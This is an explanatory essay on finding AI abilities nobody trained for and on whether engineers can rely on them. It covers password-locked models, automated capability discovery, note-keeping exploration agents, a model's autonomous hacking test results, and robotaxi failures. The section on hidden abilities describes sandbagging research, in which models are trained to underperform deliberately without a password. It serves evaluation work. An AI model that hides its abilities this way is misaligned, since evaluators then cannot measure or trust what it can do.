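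A test can also reveal an ability that nobody can use yet. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while a model worked out how to keep a legged robot upright. In real time, the robot would need about 83 decisions a second, but the models made fewer than one every two seconds. The researchers paused the simulation to show what the models could do if they became faster.

Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robot. Developers face this problem with every release, because they can't know what tools customers will add. A warehouse model that misses a man at the far end of an aisle might find him once an operator lets it zoom in, and the developer would not have tested the model with zoom.

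### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Testers can also try fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. If the model performs well after only a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. With an ordinary model, though, testers can't be sure whether fine-tuning revealed the ability or taught it.

Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They took a language model that was good at a task and trained it to give good answers only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it had to imitate a much weaker model. The training data combined two sets, in which x is a problem:

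D = { (x, weak answer to x) } ∪ { (password + x + password, strong answer to x) }

The team then tried to restore the good answers without the password. They knew how well each locked model performed with the password, so they could measure how much of that ability each method recovered. They did this for writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining errors in programs, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

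For tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a page of working. When the team locked maths and programming in the same model, examples from one could also unlock the other, even if the two had different passwords. But examples from a subject the team had never locked helped little, so testers still need a rough idea of where to look.

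The quality of the examples mattered too. When the examples were answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below its own hidden level, however many examples it received. This would be a serious limitation when a model is better at a task than any available teacher.

If testers have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In one of the team's methods, the model answers 640 problems in each round, and a program selects 64 answers for further training, taking correct ones first. If the model gets one problem in ten right, it produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill all the places. If it gets only one in 1,000 right, a round has a 47% chance of producing any correct answers, and the program fills the remaining places with wrong ones. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the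 hidden programming ability, but it did much worse on maths when the model had learned to imitate a very weak model and so almost never found a correct answer.

Abilities hidden behind a password may also be unusually easy to recover. In the main experiments, the team added the lock by fine-tuning models after their original training, and such changes may be superficial and easy to undo. They tested this on small models trained on a simple task involving sequences of functions. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that received it afterwards, though the total was still small.

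Researchers have since built models that hide abilities more deeply. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a "circuit-broken" model, which starts with a password lock and is then trained further so that its internal states, not just its answers, change when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal states directly, without changing its parameters, recovered abilities as well as fine-tuning did on eleven password-locked models but recovered nothing from circuit-broken ones. A method can therefore work well on one kind of hidden ability and fail completely on another, and nobody knows which kind an ability that arose by accident would resemble.

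It is also unclear how often further training creates abilities. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a growing consensus that common forms of reinforcement learning mostly make a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Researchers can check this by letting the original model try each problem many times. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average would usually fail an ordinary test, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. Training that raises its success rate to 90% would look like a new ability on the ordinary test, although the model could already produce the answer. The distinction may not matter much for safety, since anyone who can fine-tune the model can use the ability either way.

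### Models that invent tasks for other models

Fine-tuning helps only after somebody has chosen a task. In Lu, Hu and Clune's *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), a language model called the scientist proposes tasks for a model called the subject. The two can be the same model.

The scientist first sees a random sample of the tasks it has already found. It proposes a new kind of task and writes a program that contains the instructions, at least two examples and a way of scoring the answers. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject. The system compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless the scientist judges it "interestingly new". The subject then attempts the task several times, and the system records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness.

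When OpenAI's GPT-4o played both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at a cost of about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online. But when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to make the replacement.

Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results. The participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their scoring of GPT-4o's answers mostly matched the automatic scoring, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The automatic scores were slightly too high, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, where an unexpected success would matter most.

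One of the paper's examples shows how hard scoring can be. GPT-4o was asked to work out an object's shape from its front, side and top views, and the researchers present its answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. But GPT-4o described a square pyramid that is 3 units high from base to apex and 5 units high in total, and mentioned nothing underneath to account for the other 2 units. The task may also be inconsistent. Read literally, the front view shows a 4-unit square with a 3-unit triangle on top, which would be 7 units tall, while the side view is 5 units tall.

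The search was also far from complete. About 27% of the proposals over the whole run were new tasks, and the rate was still around 20% at the end, so a longer run would have found more. These figures cover only the kinds of task that GPT-4o tends to propose. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced it as the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, the search found 2,873 new tasks, including unusual ones such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Repeated runs with the same scientist gave similar collections, so a developer would probably learn more by changing the scientist than by repeating a run.

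The experiments used only text, and the subject had to answer in a single turn. A version for the warehouse robot would need a scientist that could propose scenes, as well as a way to create images of them. The scientist might well suggest a person on the floor, because workplace accidents are a common topic on the web, but it would be less likely to suggest something people seldom write about. Lu and colleagues recommend their method as a supplement to existing tests, not a replacement.

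### Agents left to explore

A tester can also give a model an environment without a task. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues did this in *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026). They connected Claude Opus 4.7 to a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and ran thirteen separate copies for 30 hours each. Each agent (a model that acts repeatedly in an environment) received text descriptions of its surroundings, six commands, such as jump, place and throw, and files for notes. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and the agent's session but kept the notes. The instructions described the agent as curious but set no goal.

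Six of the thirteen agents discovered a throwing technique that the researchers did not know their own simulator allowed. If an agent throws a block while it is moving upwards in a jump, the block keeps the agent's speed as well as the speed of the throw. For a throw straight up at speed v by an agent rising at speed u, the block climbs a distance of

h = (v + u)² / 2g

above the point of release, where g is the strength of gravity. With invented values of 20 metres a second for v and 5 for u, the block rises 56% further than it would in a throw from the ground. One agent compared throws from the air and the ground at the same settings. It also predicted that a throw made while falling would not go as far, and the test confirmed this.

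The researchers then gave the experienced agents four goals and compared them with thirteen new agents that had no notes. One goal was to get as many objects as possible onto the island's highest point. The experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and the new ones 3.5. The difference had to come from the notes, because the model's parameters were the same for both groups. When the team deleted every mention of the throwing technique from one agent's notes, it took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the highest point, up from 60 seconds.

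Notes could also make an agent worse. One agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. The note was false, and deleting it let the agent build taller towers. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never stood on one, either during its 30 hours or in the later tests.

Models are usually tested before release without any notes they may later keep. If a model keeps notes while in use, its abilities may grow or shrink, even if nobody changes the model. For example, a warehouse robot could pass every test on its first day and later write down, wrongly, that people on the floor are always mechanics.

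Free exploration also depends a good deal on luck. If the true rate of discovering the throwing technique is six in thirteen, a single agent would miss it 54% of the time, and five agents would all miss it about 5% of the time. But if only one agent in 100 would discover a technique, thirteen agents would all miss it 88% of the time. Somebody also has to notice each discovery. Cloos and colleagues used a language model to sort the agents' activities into a fixed list of types, and they acknowledge that the list limits how much variety they can detect.

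The study's title asks whether the agents were playing. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said the paper does not establish that they were, according to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*. Her objection doesn't affect the throwing result, which the researchers could measure without knowing why the agents explored. However, agents need a safe place to explore, and Cloos and colleagues say a robot in a factory should not improvise.

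### Cyber capability as an untrained ability

An unexpected ability can be dangerous enough that a developer has to find it before release. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security companies because it was worried about how well the model could find and exploit security flaws. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* states that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that the model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

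If this is right, attacking computer systems was an untrained task for Mythos Preview, but the model's exposure to the task was probably high. Public code collections contain many records of security flaws and their repairs, and a programmer has to understand a flaw to repair or exploit it. The ability looks more like several well-practised skills applied to a new purpose than like a new skill. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to check this.

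Anthropic first measured the ability by having the model search for unreported flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that their greatest concern in internal testing was that the model could turn flaws into working attacks and link those attacks into a complete chain.

In external tests by AISI, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that this version completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which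 no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

The number of steps may explain why models that looked similar on short exercises differed so much on the simulation. As with exact-match scores on long answers, small gains at each step compound. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would finish 3% of its attempts, while one at 96.3% would finish 30%. Real attempts don't fit this exactly, because a model can retry a failed step. The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six could also be partly luck, because three in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

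AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access, so its results show what the model can do when directed, not what it would do unasked. The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model can't reliably attack well-protected networks by itself. The Decoder treats this as an open question, which seems fairer, since AISI didn't test the model against active defenders.

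Both organisations found the ability before general release because they were looking for it. AISI had tracked cyber capability since 2023, moving from chat questions to security exercises and then to simulated attacks as models improved. The pace of improvement still surprised AISI. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The case is good evidence that testers can find a dangerous ability in a category they already monitor, but it provides little evidence about whether they would find one in an unmonitored category.

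### Whether a search can cover enough

The dispute over systematic search is partly about what the search has to achieve. A developer doesn't need to know whether a model can design a language for echolocating animals. If serious harm mostly requires a few general skills, such as programming and long-term planning, testers can track those skills and investigate whenever one improves. The cyber case fits this view fairly well, because the ability developed from coding and reasoning, which every developer measures.

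*LLM Capability Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, goes further and claims that testers can put limits on what they have missed. Roughly, the tests establish an inner region of what the model has been shown to do, and a mathematical argument gives an outer region that it can't exceed. The gap between them measures how incomplete the search is, and an untested task gets a range of possible risk. The outer region is difficult to draw from test results because testers would need to know the best score the model could reach on each test. With imperfect prompts and tools, they learn only that the best score is at least as high as the one they measured.

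Those who think the space of tasks is too large to search can argue that testing every skill separately could still miss what a model can do when it combines several of them with a new tool and a month of its own notes. Automated discovery was still finding new tasks at a steady rate after 5,000 rounds, and a different scientist model found tasks in areas the first had hardly explored. The hidden-ability experiments do not show that testers can discover an unknown ability, because Greenblatt and colleagues always knew which tasks they had locked.

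A blind version of those experiments would help settle the matter. One team would hide abilities in a model by several methods, and another would search for them without knowing what or how many they were. If the searchers usually found nearly all the dangerous ones, the case for systematic search would be much stronger. If they mainly found abilities that resembled those that existing benchmarks test, the sceptics would be right about the abilities that matter most.

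Developers could also estimate what they have missed by running two independent searches. If one search finds a abilities, the other finds b, and c of these are the same, the total number is roughly

N ≈ a·b / c

Suppose one team finds 60 abilities, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate will be too low if some abilities are hard for both teams to find, which is likely when they use similar models or read the same literature.

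The most direct evidence would come from what users discover after release. Developers could publish a list of the abilities they found beforehand, then record every important ability that users discovered later and whether any existing method would have caught it. A long record with few serious omissions would support the optimists, at least for similar models and uses. If users kept finding abilities in categories that nobody had thought to test, that would support the sceptics, even if every benchmark score had been correct.

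## Whether engineers can rely on an ability they did not specify

Once testers have found an untrained ability and measured how often it works, engineers have to decide whether they should let anything else depend on it. For example, a warehouse company might cancel its hourly checks on night staff because its patrolling robot reports people on the floor. The best evidence on such decisions comes from self-driving cars, because their developers disagree about how much to specify and regulators publicly investigate their failures.

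### Too many situations to write down

The British company Wayve sells driving software to carmakers. When Alex Kendall founded it in 2017, other developers mostly divided driving into tasks such as perception, mapping and planning, and wrote much of the code by hand. Wayve instead trained one neural network to turn sensor data directly into the car's movements, an approach called end-to-end learning. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall argues that every drive contains something new: "You're never going to see every experience in your training data." On the day of the interview, his car had come across a road worker who was rolling out some kind of carpet at a pedestrian crossing and who had no intention of stepping into the road.

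McDonald and Yu, engineers who work on Boston Dynamics' robot Spot, similarly say that they can plan for stairs and forklifts on industrial sites, but that many other obstacles are hard to predict. This argument against relying only on rules is hard to dispute, since even thirty yes-or-no facts about a street, such as whether it is raining and whether the worker has stepped off the kerb, allow about a billion combinations.

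Kendall also says that Wayve's cars show sensible behaviour that emerged from training. At a turn with a blocked view, the car edges forward until its cameras have a clear view, and in London fog it slows down. He credits a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. But human drivers do both, and Wayve trains on human driving, so the data probably contained plenty of examples. Kendall gives no figures for how often the cars behave this way.

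After learning to drive in the UK, Wayve's software needed hundreds of hours of US data to come within 10% of the company's best performance, and much less data for each later market. Scores for safety and smoothness were almost the same everywhere. The software's handling of road signs, navigation and local rules carried over less well. For example, a driver may turn right at a red light in much of the US but not in Germany. These are the company's own results, but the pattern is plausible because cars and pedestrians move in much the same way everywhere, while traffic laws can't be worked out from watching how objects move.

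Kendall says developers need a robust argument that the car's behaviour is safe, and can't just add data and hope that errors disappear. He also lists finding regressions (things a new version does worse than the old one) among the main research problems. But he doubts the value of combining a learned system with a rule-based one, which he says can give "the worst of both worlds".

### What a requirement adds

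Safety engineers usually start from a requirement, which states what a system must do, under which conditions and how reliably. Without one, testers have nothing to measure success against. Suppose a warehouse robot raises an alert when it sees a man on the floor, but no requirement says it must. A new version that ignores him can pass every test, because none of them checks for the alert.

A requirement also sets limits. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A robotaxi's domain might include local roads in sunshine but exclude motorways and blizzards. Outside its domain, the car doesn't have to keep driving, but it still has to stop safely. Nobody has defined a domain for an ability discovered by accident, so an operator can't know when to stop trusting it.

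Two standards turn these ideas into procedures. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software fails to recognise a person in an unusual position. The standard's term for such a weakness is a functional insufficiency. Developers who follow it have to identify the conditions that trigger these weaknesses, test the hazardous situations they know about, and gather evidence that the remaining unknown ones pose an acceptably low risk. They also have to watch for new hazards after release.

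UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products, mainly vehicles without a human driver. Koopman led the drafting, and it was first published in 2020. Developers have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. They also have to update the argument when the product changes and track measurements that would reveal a false assumption. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular design or pass mark.

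Both standards allow learned components. A developer could use a general model to detect people on the floor and include its test results in a safety case.

Kendall's objection still applies, because nobody can write a requirement for every scene. Engineers can reduce the problem by specifying one response for many situations, such as braking for anything solid in the car's path. Koopman proposes a broader requirement that a robotaxi should be no more dangerous than a careful, competent human driver, whatever happens on the road. This covers situations that nobody has listed, but testers can check it only in situations they think of or encounter.

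### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco shows what can happen in a situation that developers did not expect. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from two investigation reports. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars pulled away. A pedestrian, crossing against her signal on the far side of the junction, walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

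The Cruise software was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the paths the software predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it was not designed to act on that possibility. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph and threw her towards the Cruise car. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. Immediate braking at that point would still have avoided contact, but the car sped up slightly.

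The software last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It then commanded the car to brake and steer because it had detected something in the space ahead, although it no longer reliably identified what it was. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about 0.05 seconds later. Its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and begun a programmed manoeuvre to pull over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them after the collision but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because a wheel was slipping. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

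Investigators hired by Cruise found no hardware or software fault, so Koopman treats the crash as an example of functional insufficiency. The sensor data was enough to show that a person was under the car, but the software had no way to combine it. Cruise employees told investigators that expecting the car to track a pedestrian through such an event was unrealistic, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that the danger had developed in view of the car's sensors for several seconds.

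Cruise had built its software for driving, with separate stages for detecting, classifying and tracking objects, so the crash did not test general-purpose models. A current vision-language model might recognise a pair of legs beside a wheel in a photograph, but that would not show it could do so in time to keep a car from moving.

The crash also doesn't show that specified behaviour is safer than learned behaviour. The car dragged the pedestrian while performing a manoeuvre that engineers had specified for safety. Two other specified responses limited the harm, and neither required the car to identify her. It braked because something was in its way, and later stopped because its wheel was slipping. A simple response to a broad range of conditions can therefore help even when the software hasn't correctly identified what is happening.

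Koopman's evidence is incomplete because large parts of the technical report are redacted, and the law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator excludes vehicle safety. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. That assumption makes the facts that count against Cruise more credible, but other mistakes may remain hidden.

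### School buses and a fix that did not hold

A system can also fail to do something its developers clearly specified. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of it, near the children, and past its extended stop arm. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation the next month. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA wrote that similar incidents had probably occurred before.

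NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. According to Waymo, these features began causing the fault only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo changed the software so that waiting took precedence, and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

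If this account is right, it is a clear example of an ability lost between versions. Waymo's engineers changed one part of the software, and the cars got worse at something that depended on another part. Testing only whether the new predictions were more accurate could have missed the problem. To catch it, the company would also have had to repeat its school-bus tests with the complete system.

The account may not explain every incident. Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down, whereas Waymo described cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, which was before the August release. She doesn't date each one, so all nine could have happened after the release.

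The November update did not end the violations. The Austin school district had counted 19 by late November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the district complained that five of them came after Waymo's reassurance of 5 November. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, since the rollout took until 17 November. But by late January the count had reached 23, and a district spokesman told Blad that violations had continued after the December recall. Koopman counts the November update and the recall as two failed fixes, but they were probably one attempt, because the remedy in the recall report is the update Waymo had already installed.

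In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and has not yet reached a conclusion. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents happened after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That suggests an improvement, although the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on somebody recording the violation. Even by Waymo's account, its cars kept receiving citations for about four months after the update was complete.

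A different kind of failure occurred in Austin, where the software correctly treated a scene as uncertain but its human fallback failed. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

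### Whether learning made the problem harder to fix

Engineers can often correct a hand-written rule by changing a few lines of code. To correct learned behaviour, they usually have to collect examples and retrain the model, which may not fix every case and can change other behaviour too. Kendall accepts that nobody can trace the actions of a complex learned system to a single line of code. Waymo collected more data in December 2025 by recording the Austin district's school buses, apparently to improve how its cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

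Koopman had predicted that end-to-end learning would improve ordinary driving but make unusual cases harder to fix, and he speculates that the school-bus failures might be an example. In its recall report, Waymo says only that the method of predicting other road users changed. It doesn't say whether that method was learned, or how much of the software was. The case shows that an important behaviour can remain unreliable for months even when the law is clear and there is video of the failures, but it doesn't establish that learning was the reason.

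Comparisons with human drivers are also hard to interpret. An Austin school police official told The Texas Tribune that "The Waymos were not learning", and Koopman quotes him as saying that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the autumn term did not get a second ticket. But cars that share software behave more like one driver than like hundreds. A ticket for one car changes nothing until the company updates the fleet, and a successful update then corrects every car at once.

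Koopman also compares 24 violations among about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with a rate of roughly 1% among human drivers. A robotaxi probably spends far more of the day on the road than a private car and so meets more school buses. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that the cars pass safely through thousands of encounters a week and outperform people, but he gives no violation rate for the cars or for people.

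Koopman would have removed stopped school buses from the cars' operational design domain until Waymo could show it had solved the problem. The company could, for instance, have avoided bus routes at certain times or made its cars treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined.

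Waymo did restrict its cars after other faults. When some drove into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted motorway driving after cars entered closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA recall notice. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, treats the construction-zone fault as the third of its kind. But a restriction protects people straight away, without anyone needing to understand or retrain the software.

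People noticed the school-bus failures because a law defined the correct behaviour and cameras on the buses recorded violations. An unspecified ability usually has no definition of correct behaviour and no record of failures. If the warehouse robot stopped detecting people on the floor after an update, its log would contain fewer alerts, and its operators might mistake this for an improvement.

### How to tell what an update has broken

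Koopman argues that Waymo's record of more than 100 million miles is weak evidence about its current cars, because most of those miles were driven with earlier software. This is somewhat overstated, since successive versions may behave alike in most situations, but the company needs separate evidence of how alike they are. For example, a long record of safe driving could not show that the version released in August would wait for school buses.

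General-purpose models can lose abilities too. In Junca and Junca's tests, newer versions of Gemini missed more of the laboratory falls than older versions did. This is only one task with unusual thermal images, and it doesn't show that Gemini got worse overall. But Google had not promised that Gemini could detect falls in such images, so a company that relied on this ability would have had to discover the loss itself.

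The best way to compare two versions is to give them the same cases and see where their outputs differ. In this invented example, both versions of the warehouse model process 1,000 photographs of people who need help.

| | New version raises the alarm | New version misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old version raised the alarm | 870 | 30 |
| Old version missed the person | 10 | 90 |

The detection rate falls only slightly, from 90% to 88%, but the new version misses 30 people whom the old one found and finds only 10 whom the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. A split of 24 to 16 would be much weaker evidence of a decline, because chance would produce one at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

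The number of disagreements between two versions of a model means little by itself, because a model may answer the same request differently the second time. At the 4% rate that Junca and Junca measured for Gemini, 1,000 photographs would produce about 40 disagreements even without an update. Testers should therefore run each version several times and look at which cases change consistently.

An update can also make a system less safe without changing its detection rate. If the new version missed 20 cases that the old one detected, and detected 20 that the old one missed, the rate would stay the same. But if the 20 newly missed cases all showed people in dark clothing, night patrols would be less safe. Engineers need to compare the results for each important condition as well as the overall score.

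### How Spot responds to hazards

Boston Dynamics uses a general model for part of the problem and engineered behaviour for the rest. McDonald and Yu explain that the company's robot Spot normally uses five stereo cameras to build a three-dimensional map and find places where it can safely step. The map can smooth out a thin wire or miss a glass door. A wheeled cart may look like a stable platform, although it would roll away under the robot's foot.

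The company added a general object detector to recognise such things. An engineer gives it a short description or a few example images, and it marks matching objects in the camera view. Adding a new type of hazard this way is much easier than training a detector from scratch.

The navigation software then responds differently to each type of object. Spot should keep away from a ladder or a glass door. It may step over a wire but not on it, and it should walk around a puddle unless there is no other route. The model identifies the object, and engineers decide how the robot may respond.

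The division lets engineers test the two parts separately. They can measure how often the detector finds wires and, with a simulated detection, check that the robot always steps over them. McDonald and Yu explain that if the software reacts too readily, false detections can block the robot's path and leave it stuck, but if it reacts too little, the robot may walk into the hazard. They don't report how often either happens, so their account is better evidence for the design than for the product's performance.

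Kendall's criticism of hybrid systems has some merit here. A label carries much less information than the image, and the navigation software can't use what the label leaves out. In the Cruise crash, the software detected the pedestrian's legs but never classified them, so nothing later in the system treated them as part of a person. An end-to-end network might have used that partial evidence, although nobody has shown that it would have.

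The design also has to include a response for each hazard. The first release covered carts, wires, ladders and the moving objects Spot could already avoid. A person on the floor would be easy to add to the detector's list, but somebody would first have to think of it. Asking a general question, such as whether anything looks wrong, could help engineers find candidates for the list, which they could then turn into requirements.

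### Turning the robot's alert into a requirement

Suppose the warehouse robot has unexpectedly reported a man on the floor, and its operator wants to depend on such reports. The engineers would first have to define the condition the robot should report. "Injured" is a poor choice because the robot can't examine anyone, and even a doctor might be unsure from a photograph. "Lying on the floor" is easier to observe but includes mechanics at work. The following invented rules don't require the robot to decide from one image whether somebody is hurt.

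| What the robot observes | What it must do |
|---|---|
| A person lying still for 10 seconds | Stop two metres away, speak, and send video to the control room |
| A person lying down but moving, as a mechanic might | Ask whether they need help, and send video if nobody answers within 15 seconds |
| A possible person partly hidden behind something | Look from another angle, and send video if still uncertain |
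| A person kneeling or crouching | Continue the patrol |

The last rule carries a deliberate risk, because someone who is ill may kneel before collapsing. Because the rule is written down, a safety officer can object to it. When the alert was only something the model happened to do, nobody had decided to take that risk, and nobody could say who was responsible for it.

The engineers then need a test set. If it covers five body positions, four degrees of concealment, three levels of light and three distances, there are 180 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the robot detects at least 95% of people in each combination, they would need 59 successes in a row for each, or 10,620 staged scenes. Because each scene combines one position, one degree of concealment, one light level and one distance, a balanced set of 295 scenes would be enough to test each setting at least 59 times. But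 such a small set could miss a failure that occurs only when two conditions coincide, such as poor light and a partly hidden body. The team could test the most worrying pairs more heavily and exclude the pairs it can't cover from the robot's operational design domain.

The set also needs scenes that should not cause an alarm, such as rolled tarpaulins, dummies and coats on the floor. Engineers should keep part of the set from the people who adjust the prompt or train the model, so that they can't fit the system to the test. Staged scenes can't fully represent real emergencies, so the operator should add every real incident and near miss to later versions of the test, with the consent of the people shown.

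The team then sets limits on misses and false alarms. If the robot examines 2,000 scenes a night and control room staff can accept one false alarm a night, the false alarm rate must not exceed 0.05%. The team could show this with about 6,000 varied scenes without a false alarm, or roughly three nights of patrols. The limit on misses depends on how soon somebody else would find the person. A robot that misses 5% of people on each pass would miss 0.25% after two passes if the errors were independent, but they often aren't, because a pallet that hides a man on one pass will probably hide him on the next. Approaching from the other end of the aisle would help more than repeating the same route.

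The fallback should not depend on the model it backs up. For example, a simple program could compare each aisle with an earlier scan and stop the robot when something about the size of a person has appeared on the floor. Like the Cruise car's response to occupied space, this would work without identifying the object. The robot should also never keep driving while a person might be in its path or under it.

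Human fallbacks need testing as well. The remote worker's wrong answer in Austin shows why the control room should sometimes receive staged videos of emergencies, so that the operator can measure how often staff would dismiss a real one. The control room must also handle many requests at once. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, quotes Waymo's account of a power cut in December 2025, when Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The cars sent so many confirmation requests that some replies came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. If nobody answers the warehouse robot within a set time, it should call for help instead of resuming its patrol.

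Finally, the operator should keep the model on a fixed version and repeat the tests before accepting a new one. The operator should also repeat them before accepting changes to the prompt, the camera, the navigation software or the robot's route, since a change to a different part of Waymo's system broke its response to school buses. The team should compare the old and new versions under each condition, limit how much performance may worsen in any of them, and keep the old version available in case problems appear after the update.

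By this stage, the engineers have written rules for finding people on the floor and gathered labelled examples, so for practical purposes it is no longer an untrained task, even if nobody has changed the model's parameters. The robot may still notice things nobody specified, such as smoke or a leaking drum, and the operator can let it report them as long as the extra messages don't overwhelm the staff. But the company shouldn't remove a smoke detector or cancel an inspection because of those reports until it has done the same work for each type of hazard.
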